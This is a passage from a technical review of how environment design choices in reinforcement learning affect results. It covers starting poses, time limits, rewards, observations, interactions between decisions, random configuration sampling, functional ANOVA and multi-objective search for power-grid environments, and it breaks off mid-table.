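| Hopper | 529 | 326 | 203 | 330 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,002 | 2,118 | −116 | 200 |

The gaps for Walker2D and Ant are large enough to trust without a formal test. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, agents trained from the default pose scored higher, but only by 116 points. That difference is well within the noise, so varied starting poses may have slightly harmed performance, slightly helped it or had no effect.

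The Hopper figures are also doubtful because Reda and colleagues list the same two scores for κ = 0.5 and κ = 1, which looks like a copying error. At κ = 0.4, agents trained on matching poses averaged 995 and those trained from the default pose averaged 397, a gap well above the threshold.

Varied starting poses slowed training less for HalfCheetah and Ant than for the other robots. Reda and colleagues suggest this is because these two are stable after a fall and soon settle into similar positions wherever they start. Even so, Ant agents trained from the default pose scored about half as much when tested at κ = 1 as agents trained at κ = 1.

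Reda and colleagues conclude that varied starting poses make learning harder but the resulting policy more robust. The table doesn't show how agents trained on varied poses perform from the default pose, which an engineer whose robot always starts upright would also want to know.

#### Control frequency

An environment can make the agent hold each action for several simulator steps. In Walker2D and Hopper, the agent learned best when it chose a new action at every step. In Ant, it did best when it held each action for two steps, and in Humanoid, for three or four. The choice made little difference in HalfCheetah.

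This comparison changed the learning as well as the environment. TD3 adjusted its networks once per action, so an agent that held each action for four steps made a quarter as many adjustments in the same simulated time. Walker2D and Hopper may have done worse because of slower control, fewer adjustments or both. Ant and Humanoid improved despite fewer adjustments, so slower control is the more likely explanation for their improvement.

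#### Time limits

Episodes stop after 1,000 steps even if the robot is still running well. This matters because of how TD3 learns to predict future reward. After each step it moves its prediction towards a target:

*y* = *r* + *γ* · *I* · *Q̂*(*s′*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, *γ* is the discount factor (0.99 in this study) and *Q̂*(*s′*) is the current prediction for the next situation. *I* is 0 if the episode has really ended and 1 otherwise. It should be 0 when a robot falls, because no more reward will follow, but 1 when time runs out, because the robot could have kept going.

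Suppose a robot earns 3 points per step and could do so indefinitely. Its discounted future reward is 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300 points. With *I* = 1, the target is 3 + 0.99 · 300 = 300. If the program treats the time limit like a fall and sets *I* to 0, the target is only 3. The agent doesn't observe how much time has passed, so it receives contradictory targets, 300 and 3, for the same situation.

Reda and colleagues set *I* to 1 whenever time ran out. Performance improved markedly for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others. They presented this result only as learning curves, but it has more support than most of their findings. The formula predicts the improvement, the effect was largest where time ran out most often, as expected, and earlier experiments with another algorithm had found the same.

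#### Survival bonus

Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D agents with a survival bonus of 0, 1 or 5 points per step, then tested them all without the bonus so the scores were comparable. Agents trained with the default bonus of 1 scored far higher than the others. Those trained with no bonus did not learn to walk and fell forward. Those trained with a bonus of 5 balanced and never took a step, which makes sense because standing through a full episode earned them 5,000 points.

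This finding is convincing even without a test, because falling, standing and walking are different outcomes. It shows only that 1 works better than 0 and 5 for this robot, not that 1 is the best value.

#### Contact signals and other observations

PyBullet gives the agent yes-or-no signals showing which of the robot's feet are touching the ground, while MuJoCo, another popular simulator, does not. When Reda and colleagues removed these signals, the final score fell for Ant but not for Hopper, Walker2D or HalfCheetah. They attribute this to Ant having more contact points, six compared with HalfCheetah's four, but their appendix swaps these two numbers. If the appendix is right, HalfCheetah has the most contact points, and its score did not fall without the signals.

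The result for Ant may also be due to chance. In the runs of Raffin and colleagues, Ant's scores varied far more between seeds than any other robot's, so Ant is the most likely to show a large difference between two sets of ten runs when the decision has no effect. By the rough threshold above, even a drop of 800 points would not be significant.

Two other additions to the observations mainly affected how fast the agents learned. The first was the coordinates of each joint, which the agent could in principle calculate from the joint angles. They helped Humanoid learn faster but did not change its final score, and they barely helped Walker2D. The second was a signal marking the current phase of the stride. It helped Hopper early in training but did not raise its final score, and it made no difference to HalfCheetah. If training had stopped early, both additions would have appeared to improve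 performance.

### Power grids

Wolgast and Nieße cite the results on walking robots as a reason to expect that environment design also matters for power grids. They tested four design decisions on two problems. In the voltage problem, five generators in a small urban grid adjust their reactive power to reduce losses at low cost. Reactive power affects voltages but does no useful work. In the dispatch problem, 42 generators in a larger grid have to meet demand as cheaply as possible.

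In Wolgast and Nieße's baseline design, the agent trained on realistic time series, observed only the quantities it needed and took one action per episode. Its reward was −*J* − *P*, the negative sum of cost and penalty. They compared 13 variants across the four decisions: three for training data, three for observations, three for episodes and four for rewards. They trained each variant ten times with DDPG, the predecessor of TD3, for one million steps on the voltage problem and two million on the dispatch problem.

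Every agent was tested on the same 6,720 held-out situations for each problem. One score is the share of situations in which the agent broke a limit, and the other is its average percentage error in cost compared with a conventional solver's solution. The cost error covers only situations in which the agent broke no limit, so an agent can't improve its score by overloading lines. But two designs' cost errors may therefore cover different situations, and a design that stays within the limits only in easy ones may look better than it is.

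Wolgast and Nieße published boxplots, which show the median, the middle half of the runs and any outliers. This gives much more information about the spread across seeds than an average does. They reported no formal tests, and they use "significant" to mean large. They compared nine alternatives with a baseline on two problems and two scores, which makes 36 comparisons. If no decision had any effect, we would expect about two false positives from testing each comparison at the 0.05 level.

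Some differences are so large that no test is needed. If all ten runs of one design score higher than all ten runs of another, a permutation test gives a p-value of about 0.00001.

#### Training data

The choice of training data made the largest difference. Agents trained on realistic time series beat those trained on random grid states on both scores and both problems. Agents trained on states drawn from a normal distribution around the data's average sometimes came close. On the voltage problem, for example, they broke limits in 1.57% of situations, compared with 1.19% for agents trained on the time series. Agents trained on uniformly random states almost never found permissible settings on that problem.

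Wolgast and Nieße looked for the reason and found that a conventional solver failed on more than 99% of the uniformly sampled states. Each value in these states was within the range of the realistic data, but the combinations were impossible. The agents had therefore trained almost entirely on problems without a solution.

Uniform sampling failed by a large enough margin to be convincing on its own, and the failure has a clear explanation. The difference between 1.57% and 1.19% is much less certain because it amounts to about 25 of the 6,720 test situations. The experiment also didn't test a mixture of realistic and random states.

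#### Redundant observations

Adding voltages, line loads and power exchanged with neighbouring grids increased the number of observations from 233 to 352 in the voltage problem and from 201 to 691 in the dispatch problem. With these additions, agents came slightly closer to the optimal cost but broke the limits slightly more often. Wolgast and Nieße had expected the additions to help agents respect the limits.

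These differences were small, and ten runs are too few to establish whether they are real. In later experiments, Wolgast found that redundant observations could help agents respect the limits and that adding random states to the training data could also help, contrary to the 2024 results.

Supplying the redundant observations lengthened training by about 30%, because the environment has to calculate the power flows both before and after the agent acts. Wolgast and Nieße call this figure rough because they couldn't use identical hardware for every run. They recommend leaving the redundant observations out, and the longer training time supports that advice better than the scores do.

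#### Episode length

Wolgast and Nieße also compared one action per episode with five. They couldn't change only this decision, because an agent that acts repeatedly needs to see what its last action did. The baseline observations include only demand, prices and other quantities that the agent can't influence, so they would stay the same throughout the episode. Wolgast and Nieße therefore gave redundant observations to both the five-action agents and the one-action agents in this comparison.

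They tried the five-action episodes with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9. One action was better in every case except for broken limits in the dispatch problem. There, the median share of test situations with broken limits was 1.24% (about 83 situations) with one action, 1.03% (about 69) with five actions and a discount factor of 0.5, and 0.96% (about 65) with five actions and a discount factor of 0.9.

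Wolgast and Nieße had expected this benefit from longer episodes. But the advantage is small and appeared in only one of the two problems, so it needs another experiment before anyone relies on it.

#### Reward

Two of the four rewards used the baseline formula, one with its original penalty and one with a penalty ten times higher. The other two used the formula that leaves out cost until all limits hold and then adds a constant *k*. Wolgast and Nieße took 1,000 random states with random actions and set *k* to either the average or the worst cost among them.

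On both problems, the original penalty produced the lowest cost error and the most broken limits. The worst-case *k* produced the highest cost error and, in a typical run, the fewest broken limits. This trade-off is probably real, since the formulas imply it and it appeared on both problems.

The other two rewards ranked differently on the two problems. On the voltage problem, the tenfold penalty beat the average *k* on both scores. On the dispatch problem, the average *k* gave a much lower cost error and more consistent runs. Their rates of broken limits on that problem were almost equal, at 0.126% and 0.097%, a difference of about two situations out of 6,720.

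Wolgast and Nieße explain the reversal by how cost and violations are related. When they tried random actions, settings that cost less tended to break fewer limits in the voltage problem (a correlation of 0.78) and more limits in the dispatch problem (−0.42). An agent that learns both aims at once benefits when they agree, but trades one for the other when they conflict. This explanation is plausible, but the two problems differ in size and many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm it.

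Two of the ten dispatch runs with the worst-case *k* broke limits in 26% and 69% of situations. Wolgast and Nieße left these runs out of the boxplot to keep the others readable, and reported them in the caption. This reward has the best median result on limits, which the two runs barely affect, but its mean is poor. Even if the other eight agents had broken no limits, the mean would be 9.5% of situations.

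An operator who trains several agents and tests them before use could discard the failures, so the median is more informative in that case. The failures matter more if the operator can train only one agent. Ten runs are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely or to show that the reward caused the failures. The 95% confidence interval for two failures in ten runs is about 3% to 56%, and a comparison with a design that had no failures in ten runs gives a p-value of 0.47.

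### Decisions that interact

Reda and colleagues ran into a limitation of this method when they changed what the agent's actions control. By default, the agent sets the torque at each joint, but it can instead choose a target angle and let a simple controller calculate the torque. With target angles, agents easily learned to collect the survival bonus by holding a fixed standing pose, a problem that was worst in Walker2D.

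To get around this, Reda and colleagues trained Walker2D from varied starting poses for 180,000 steps, then returned to the default pose. They also increased the random noise the agents used for exploration. With these changes, target angles often sped up early learning but sometimes lowered the final score. How much target angles helped thus depended on at least two other decisions, the survival bonus and the starting poses.

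Two decisions interact when the effect of one depends on the other. Here are invented average scores for a walking robot, with every agent tested from the same pose:

| | Trained from one pose | Trained from varied poses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sets torques | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Agent sets target angles | 600 | 2,400 |

The baseline design uses torques and one starting pose. Switching to target angles lowers the score by 1,400 points, and varying the starting pose lowers it by 200. An experimenter who changes one decision at a time would reject both changes and keep the baseline, even though making both gives the best score in the table. Running more seeds wouldn't help, because it would only measure the same three configurations more precisely.

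If the two effects simply added up, making both changes would give 2,000 − 1,400 − 200 = 400 points. The actual score is 2,400, so the interaction adds 2,000 points.

The choice of baseline also affects the conclusion. An experimenter who started with target angles and varied poses would find that switching to torques lowers the score by 600 points and returning to one pose lowers it by 1,800. They would decide that both features are valuable, although the robot and the four possible results are the same.

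An interaction can also make an important decision look irrelevant. Raffin and colleagues handled time limits by adding the remaining time to the agent's observations, and found that this greatly affected performance. Setting *I* to 1 when time runs out addresses the same contradiction in the learning targets, so either remedy probably matters less when the other is present. If a baseline design included both, removing one at a time might change little, and the experimenter could wrongly conclude that how time limits are handled doesn't matter.

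The grid study tested only ten of the 84 workable combinations of its design options. It has 13 variants, but the baseline appears in several comparisons. Wolgast and Nieße did not try uniformly random training data with the reward that ignores cost until all limits hold. In their grids, an agent trained this way would almost never learn about cost, because more than 99% of the uniform states have no solution. Yet their survey includes three earlier projects that trained on uniform states, and two of them used this kind of reward. Those projects involved other grids, where more of the states may have been solvable.

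Measuring an interaction takes more runs than measuring a single effect because the estimate combines the averages of four configurations instead of two. If results have a standard deviation of σ across seeds and each configuration is run *n* times, the standard error is 2σ/√*n* for an interaction and σ√(2/*n*) for a single effect. Detecting an interaction as large as a given single effect therefore takes twice as many seeds per configuration and twice as many configurations, or four times as many runs.

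Ten decisions with two options each form 45 pairs. Testing every pair would add 45 configurations to the original 11 and would still miss effects that depend on three decisions at once. The trouble with Walker2D's target angles seems to have been one of these effects. Sampling whole configurations at random is one way to cover more combinations without testing them all.

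## Sampling configurations at random: a study of 250,000 agents

Random sampling tests each decision against many settings of the others instead of a single baseline. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues used it in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020) to study more than 50 choices, training over 250,000 agents. The work appeared at the ICLR conference in 2021 as *What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?*. Most of the choices concern the learner, but some concern what the agent observes, how its actions take effect and how episodes end.

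The agents controlled Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, the same kinds of robot that Reda and colleagues studied, but in the MuJoCo simulator. They learned on-policy, meaning each update used only experience the agent had just collected. The findings are about the algorithms of 2020, but researchers still sample configurations at random. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) sampled about 64 configurations per method on each of 14 tasks, about 27,000 runs in total.

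### Eight groups around one base configuration

When Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled every choice at once, the agents learned little or nothing. One bad value, such as a learning rate of the wrong scale, can ruin a run, and more choices mean more chances to draw one. Suppose each choice had a one-in-ten chance of a ruinous value. About 59% of configurations would avoid them all with five choices, but only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, would with 50.

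Varying one choice at a time can mislead too. RMSprop, a method for updating a network's weights, has a momentum setting that carries part of each update into the next. Raising it from 0 to 0.9 makes the steps about ten times larger. Changing momentum without changing the learning rate would therefore mostly test the effect of larger steps, so momentum and the learning rate have to vary together.

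Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore sorted the choices into eight groups whose members they expected to interact:

- the policy loss, which is the formula the learner minimizes
- network architecture
- normalization and clipping
- advantage estimation, which judges how much better an action was than the agent's average one
- training setup, such as how much experience to collect between updates
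- the handling of time steps
- the optimizer
- regularization, which discourages some kinds of policy

Each experiment set the choices in one group to random values and kept the rest at a competitive base configuration. The base was close to the standard settings of PPO, a popular algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The learning rate varied in every group because it was likely to interact with many other choices.

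The study drew 2,000 or 4,000 random configurations per task for each group. The time-step group has only 96 possible combinations, so 2,000 draws covered each one about 21 times. The architecture group has about 180 million, so 4,000 draws covered almost none of them. But every draw provides evidence about every choice in the group. If a choice has two values, for example, about half of the configurations have each value, whatever else varies.

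Because of this grouping, the study can't detect interactions between choices in different groups. For example, it never varied frame skip, which makes the agent hold each action for several steps, together with observation normalization.

### The score of a configuration

Andrychowicz and colleagues trained three agents per configuration, each with a different seed, for one million steps (two million for Ant and Humanoid). They tested each agent over 100 episodes every 100,000 steps and averaged its results over all of training. The configuration's score was the median of the three averages.

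This average rewards fast learning. An agent whose score rises steadily from 300 to 3,000 over ten tests averages 1,650, so it would rank below an agent that reached 1,700 by the first test and never improved. An engineer who cares only about the finished policy might prefer the slower learner.

The median keeps one unusual run from determining a configuration's score but, like the interquartile mean, it can hide failures. If one run in five fails, two or more of a configuration's three runs will fail only about 10% of the time, so the median usually won't reflect the failures.

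### The 95th percentile for each value

Most random configurations perform too poorly for anyone to use, so Andrychowicz and colleagues looked at the top of the distribution. For each value of a choice, they found the 95th percentile of the scores of all configurations with that value. This is roughly the score an engineer could expect after fixing that value, trying 20 random settings of the group's other choices and keeping the best. On average, the best of 20 draws beats 20/21, or about 95%, of the distribution.

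The percentile needs a confidence interval because it comes from a sample. Suppose 100 configurations have frame skip 2. Each has a 95% chance of scoring below the true 95th percentile, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution with 100 draws and a probability of 0.95. To find the interval:

1. Sort the 100 scores from lowest to highest. The estimate is around the 95th score.
2. Find the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the binomial distribution, which are 90 and 99.
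3. Report the 90th and 99th lowest scores as the ends of the interval.

The true percentile lies between those two scores about 95% of the time. The method doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve, but the upper end of the interval depends entirely on the second-best configuration in the sample. (Andrychowicz and colleagues' footnote counts the ranks from the highest score. This must be a slip, because it would put the interval near the bottom.) The actual experiment had about 667 configurations for each value of frame skip, which narrows the interval to roughly the 93rd to 97th percentiles of the sample.

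A value can also raise the 95th percentile just by making training more erratic. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 300 points between configurations. If a value increased the spread between seeds from 200 to 400 points, the 95th percentile of the three-seed medians would rise by about 120 points, even though the average agent was no better.

### Values among the top 5%

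In the other analysis, Andrychowicz and colleagues took the top 5% of configurations in each experiment and counted how often each value appeared. They had drawn values uniformly, so a choice that made no difference would have about the same mix of values in the top 5% as in the whole sample.

With 2,000 configurations, the top 5% contains 100. Frame skip had three possible values, so each should appear about 33 times among them if the choice doesn't matter, with a standard deviation of about 5. A count of 55 for one value would be strong evidence that it helps, while 38 could easily be chance. Wolgast's power-grid study similarly compares the top 20% with the bottom 80%.

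The count doesn't measure how much a value helps. A value could take most of the top places by only a few points each, so the percentiles are useful alongside the count. Both analyses can also favour a value that usually fails but occasionally does very well. Such a value suits an engineer who can tune the other choices, but not one who has to get a usable agent from the first configuration.

### Time steps, observations and actions

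In the time-step group, Andrychowicz and colleagues sampled the discount factor from 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999. The discount factor had a large effect, and 0.99 worked reasonably well on every task. Like Castro, they treat the discount as part of the algorithm, and they score every agent on undiscounted reward.

They also tried holding each action for one, two or five steps. When an action lasted *n* steps, they added up the rewards and changed the discount from γ to γⁿ. Without the change in discount, holding actions for longer would also have made the agent look further ahead in simulated time, so the experiment would have changed two design decisions at once. Holding each action for two steps improved performance on two of the five tasks. Reda and colleagues also found that holding actions for longer helped two of their five robots.

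The two studies disagree about time limits. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested whether it matters if agents treat a timeout as a real ending or allow for the reward that might have followed, and found no apparent difference. They suggest that the limit of 1,000 steps was too high to matter. But Reda and colleagues used the same limit and saw marked improvements for Ant and HalfCheetah, so the limit can't be the whole explanation. Reda's agents used TD3, which learns from stored experience and corrects its predictions differently from the algorithm Andrychowicz's agents used, so the effect may depend on the learning algorithm.

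Observation normalization was crucial on every task except Hopper. The program keeps a running mean and standard deviation for each observed quantity, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. This puts quantities with very different ranges, such as joint angles and speeds, on a similar scale. An engineer can build normalization into either the environment or the agent. Clipping extreme values after normalization helped little.

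The simulator accepts actions between −1 and 1, but the agents drew theirs from a bell curve, which has no limits. Clipping turns every draw above 1 into 1. The alternative is the tanh function, which squeezes all draws smoothly into the permitted range. Tanh did slightly better overall and improved performance on HalfCheetah by 30%.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect that tanh helped mainly by making the first actions smaller. In the base configuration, the bell curve started with a standard deviation of 1, so about 32% of early draws fell outside the limits if the curve was centred on zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5, which worked best on every task except Hopper, about 5% would. An engineer who had already reduced the initial standard deviation might therefore gain little from tanh.

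Among the learner's own settings, the learning rate and the number of passes over each batch of experience mattered a great deal, while the choice between the Adam and RMSprop optimizers made little difference. Normalizing the learner's predictions of future reward was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid but clearly harmful on Walker2d, so averaging over tasks would have hidden its effect.

These judgements come from reading plots, without formal tests, and they depend on the base configuration. The architecture experiment showed that separate networks for choosing actions and predicting reward usually beat a shared one. Andrychowicz and colleagues then repeated that experiment with separate networks only, but the other groups still used a shared network and an initial standard deviation of 1 by default. The 95th percentile for HalfCheetah was 1,235 points in the time-step experiment, compared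 with 2,120 in the architecture experiment, so the time-step results might differ for stronger agents.

### More configurations or more seeds

Three seeds are too few to compare two configurations reliably, but they can be enough to estimate a decision's average effect. Let τ be the standard deviation of true performance across configurations that share one value of a choice, and σ the seed spread. With *n* random configurations and *k* seeds each, the variance of their average score is

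τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nk*)

With *k* seeds for each of *n* configurations, the seed noise averages out over all *nk* runs, but the differences between configurations average out only over the *n* configurations. Running a new configuration therefore helps more than running another seed of an old one. The variance of the difference between two values of the choice is twice the variance for one value.

Here is an invented example with 300 runs for each of two values, with τ = 300 points and σ = 200 points. The last column gives the standard error for comparing just two of the configurations.

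| Seeds per configuration | Configurations per value | Standard error of the average effect | Standard error between two configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 29 | 283 |
| 3 | 100 | 45 | 163 |
| 10 | 30 | 79 | 89 |

With three seeds, an average effect of 100 points would be detectable, but a difference of 300 points between two particular configurations could be noise. One seed per configuration gives the best estimate of the average effect. However, Andrychowicz and colleagues were interested in the best-performing configurations, and using three seeds makes it less likely that a configuration ranks among them by luck.

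It doesn't remove the problem. In this example, a configuration whose three-seed mean is 900 points above average probably has a true performance only about 780 points above, assuming normal distributions. Patterson and colleagues recommend searching first, then running the chosen configuration again.

The experimenter can also reduce the first term of the formula by accounting for the other choices. Kleuker and colleagues did this when they studied λ, a learner setting that controls how much weight the agent gives to rewards several steps ahead. They estimated its effect once on its own and once in a regression that included every other sampled setting. For one method on tasks with discrete actions, the 95% interval for the effect of a 0.1 increase in λ was −4.1 to +0.1 percentage points when estimated on its own, and −3.6 to −0.6 in the regression. But only two of their 16 intervals excluded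 zero, and about one would do so by chance if λ had no effect.

The ratio of τ to σ depends on which configurations the experimenter includes. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, studied agents that learn from recorded data. Scores varied more between configurations than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about equal. A broad search can therefore find the good configurations with few seeds, but choosing among them takes many more.

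*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports an even larger imbalance for an environment decision, the choice of reward function. It trained agents on all 25 combinations of five reward functions written by a language model and five training seeds. On DoorKey-8×8, a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door, the reward function accounted for 96% of the variance in success. With only five functions, the 95% interval ran from 66% to 100%.

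### Functional ANOVA and interactions

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits the differences between configurations into the effects of single choices and their interactions. It writes the score *f* of a configuration as a sum:

*f* = overall mean + single effects + effects of pairs + effects of larger groups

The effect of a single value is the average score of all configurations with that value, minus the overall mean. The effect of a pair of values is the average score of all configurations with both values, minus the overall mean and both single effects. If the experimenter samples the choices independently, the variances of these effects add up to the total variance, so each effect accounts for a share of it.

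In the earlier invented example of a walking robot, torques scored 2,000 with one starting pose and 1,800 with varied poses, while target angles scored 600 and 2,400 respectively. The mean of the four scores is 1,700.

| Part | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | Torques average 1,900 and target angles 1,500, or 1,700 ± 200 | 200² = 40,000 | 9% |
| Starting pose | One pose averages 1,300 and varied poses 2,100, or 1,700 ± 400 | 400² = 160,000 | 36% |
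| Interaction | Each score is 500 above or below what the single effects predict | 500² = 250,000 | 56% |

The interaction accounts for more than half of the variance, so the type of action matters more than its own small share suggests. Varied poses raise the score by 800 points on average but lower it by 200 in the baseline design, so an average effect can't replace a test in the configuration an engineer plans to use.

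*ExaTune* (2026) gives a simpler measure that needs no pairs. For each choice, it divides the variation between the averages for that choice's values by the total variation. Over a complete set of combinations, these shares add up to 100% only if the choices don't interact. In this study, they add up to 44%.

Most of the millions of combinations have no score, so functional ANOVA fits a model to predict the score of any configuration and calculates the shares from those predictions. The model is usually a random forest (an average of many decision trees). *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) describes functional ANOVA as a standard tool for studying learner settings. Errors in the model carry over to the shares, and seed noise in the scores can make the model less accurate.

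*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) applies the method to agents that look for weaknesses in simulated computer networks. For agents that received several recent observations at once, the number of observations, an environment design decision, was important. Changing the observations also changed which learner setting was worth tuning. The entropy coefficient, which encourages varied actions, was the most important setting for agents without any history but mattered much less for agents that received past observations.

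*Learning to Design RNA* (2018) examined an interaction between the environment and the learner. An exponent in the reward was among the four most important settings for agents that design RNA molecules, and high exponents worked best with fairly high learning rates. The configurations came from a search for good performance rather than from random sampling, so the results rely on the fitted model to correct for that.

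A few terrible configurations can also distort the shares. In *Tabular Benchmarks for Joint Architecture and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2019), rare combinations of settings produced huge errors, which made each setting look unimportant on its own. Repeating the analysis on only the best configurations gave a better picture of how settings matter in the range an engineer would use. The results also depend on how importance is measured. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) compared functional ANOVA with two other measures for agents playing the video game Doom, and the measures disagreed on most tasks.

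Even with a perfect model, the shares depend on the ranges the experimenter chooses to sample. If Andrychowicz and colleagues had sampled the discount factor only between 0.985 and 0.99, it might have looked irrelevant.

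## Searching for power-grid environments on two objectives

Random sampling uses most of its runs on configurations that nobody would use. A search chooses new configurations based on earlier results, so more of its runs go to promising ones. In the 2025 power-grid study, Wolgast searched for configurations that kept both cost and limit violations low. The search found designs that beat the hand-made baseline, but it selected them using noisy scores, which makes them look better than they are.

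### An outer and an inner loop

Engineers often let a program tune a learner's settings, such as its learning rate. Wolgast tuned the environment the same way. An outer loop selects an environment configuration, and an inner loop trains agents on it and returns two scores. The outer loop uses these scores to select later configurations.

Wolgast's outer loop uses NSGA-III, a genetic algorithm, from the software library Optuna. The algorithm keeps a population of configurations and ranks them by dominance, with the Pareto front first, then the configurations that only the front dominates, and so on. The best ranks survive, and if only part of a rank fits into the population, the algorithm gives priority to configurations in parts of the trade-off where there are few others. It then creates new configurations by mixing the settings of survivors and occasionally changing one at random.

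Wolgast used NSGA-III with its default settings and tried 100 configurations per grid problem. The default population in Optuna is 50, so the first 50 configurations were random and only the other 50 drew on earlier results. Optuna's developers suggest considering Bayesian methods, which fit a model to the scores so far, for searches of fewer than 1,000 configurations. Wolgast chose NSGA-III because it had beaten other methods in preliminary trials, but did not publish those trials. *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) presents a Bayesian method designed for noisy scores.

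Wolgast trained the agents in the inner loop with DDPG and kept its settings fixed, but the best environment may depend on those settings. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues tested this in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024), using a simulated spacecraft that learns to land. For several pairs of a learner setting and a reward weight, they combined 100 values of one with 100 values of the other and used ten seeds for each combination. The settings in each pair depended on each other, more strongly in some pairs than in others. In *Agent^2* (2025), a language model chooses the learner's settings after receiving the design of the observations and actions.

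### Invalid share and mean error

Wolgast scored each agent on two measures, and lower is better for both. The invalid share compares the agent with a conventional solver:

Ω = 1 − *N*(agent) / *N*(solver)

Each *N* is the number of situations in which the agent or the solver finds valid settings, which are those that respect every limit. If the solver succeeds in 900 of 1,000 situations, an agent that succeeds in 855 has an invalid share of 1 − 855/900 = 0.05, and one that succeeds in 918 has an invalid share of −0.02.

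This measure doesn't penalize an agent for failing where no valid solution exists. But an agent that fails in 50 situations the solver can handle and succeeds in 50 the solver can't has an invalid share of zero, because the successes and failures cancel out.

The mean error measures cost:

Δ*J* = (1/*N*) · Σ (*J*ᵢ − *J*ᵢ*)

Here *J*ᵢ is the agent's cost in situation *i* and *J*ᵢ* is the optimal cost according to the solver. The average covers only the *N* situations in which the agent's settings were valid. An agent that matches the solver scores zero on both measures.

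As in the 2024 study, different agents' cost scores may cover different situations. An agent that respects the limits only in easy situations has a high invalid share but can still have a low mean error, which may put its configuration at the low-cost end of the Pareto front.

### Fifteen design decisions

Wolgast's search space covers the five groups of decisions described earlier. Many of the options come from published environments, but Wolgast replaced either-or choices with continuous ranges where possible.

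| Group | Design decisions | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Penalty weight, β | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Reward | Share of the cost term kept when a limit is broken, ψ | 0 to 1 |
| Reward | Bonus for valid settings, *b* | 0 to 2 |
| Reward | Extra penalty for invalid settings, *q* | 0 to 2 |
| Reward | Measure cost as a change from the initial state | Yes or no |
| Training data | Shares of realistic, normally distributed and uniformly distributed states (three decisions) | 0% to 100% each, adding up to 100% |
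| Observations | Voltage magnitudes, voltage angles, line loads, transformer loads, power exchanged with the neighbouring grid (five decisions) | Include or leave out each one |
| Episodes | Actions per episode | 1, 3 or 5, later only 1 |
| Actions | Scale outputs to the power currently available | Yes or no |

The seven yes-or-no decisions alone have 128 combinations, more than the 100 configurations tried per problem. Wolgast also varied seven other decisions but left them out of the paper because the results were not noteworthy.

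Four of the reward decisions connect the two published formulas, −*J* − *P* and the one that ignores cost until every limit holds. Wolgast combined them as

*R* = (1 − β) · *C* + β · *V*

where *C* is the cost term and *V* the term for limits:

| | All limits hold | A limit is broken |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | −*J* | −ψ*J* |
| *V* | *b* | −*P* − *q* |

This is a weighted version of the first formula when ψ = 1 and both *b* and *q* are zero, and it has the form of the second when ψ = 0 and *b* is positive. The search can also try settings in between, such as counting half of the cost when a limit is broken. Wolgast rescaled *J* and *P* to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Otherwise, a change in the formula might affect training only because it made the rewards larger or smaller.

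An invented example shows how these decisions change what the agent learns. One action respects every limit but costs half a standard deviation more than average, so *J* = 0.5. Another overloads a line slightly (*P* = 0.2) but costs one standard deviation less than average, so *J* = −1. With β = 0.5, ψ = 1 and no bonus or extra penalty, the valid action's reward is −0.25 and the overload's is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the agent learns to overload the line. If ψ, *b* and *q* are all 0.5 instead, the valid action's reward is −0.25 + 0.25 = 0 and the overload's is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.1, so the agent learns to respect the limit.

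The fifth reward decision is whether to include losses that the agent can't influence. Suppose a grid loses 100 kilowatts on one evening and 40 on another, and the best settings would save 5 kilowatts on either. If the reward uses total losses, the difference between evenings is much larger than the agent's contribution. Subtracting the losses present before the agent acts leaves only the part it can change.

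### Budget and episode length

Wolgast gave each of the five grid problems the same training budget: 100 configurations, three seeds per configuration and 40,000 training steps per run. This makes 1,500 runs and 60 million steps, the same number of steps that the 2024 study used for three variants of its dispatch problem. Wolgast chose short runs to limit the computation and to favour designs that let agents learn quickly, but those designs may not be the best after longer training.

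Wolgast tested each agent on validation data after 25,000, 30,000, 35,000 and 40,000 steps. A configuration's score on each measure is the average over the four tests and three seeds. Averaging the tests smooths out fluctuations within a run, but each configuration still has only three independent runs.

The data were about 35,000 recorded grid states. Wolgast set aside 20% for a final test and used only 7,000 for training. He kept the training set small deliberately so that the search could test whether randomly generated states could make up for missing records.

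Wolgast originally planned to include episodes of one, three or five actions in the search. In the first trials, every length above one gave far worse results on all five problems. Differences this large would have hidden the effects of other decisions, so Wolgast fixed the episode length at one action.

Fixing the episode length made the other comparisons clearer, but the trials may have put longer episodes at a disadvantage. In 40,000 steps, an agent practises on 40,000 situations if it acts once in each, but only 8,000 if it acts five times in each. Many configurations also left out some of the observations that show an agent the results of its last action. In the 2024 study, where agents had those observations and trained for much longer, the results for five actions were less one-sided.

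### The fronts and the baseline designs

The baseline design, taken from the 2024 study, scales outputs to the available power. Wolgast and Nieße had not recommended a penalty weight, so Wolgast tested weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with ten seeds for each. The baseline agents trained for the same 40,000 steps as the others.

| Problem | The agent's task | Settings per action | Result of the search |
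|---|---|---|---|
| Economic Dispatch | Meet demand at the lowest generation cost | 42 | The front dominated all five baseline designs |
| Load Shedding | Respect the grid's limits with the cheapest cuts in demand | 16 | The baseline designs were competitive, but only at one end of the front |
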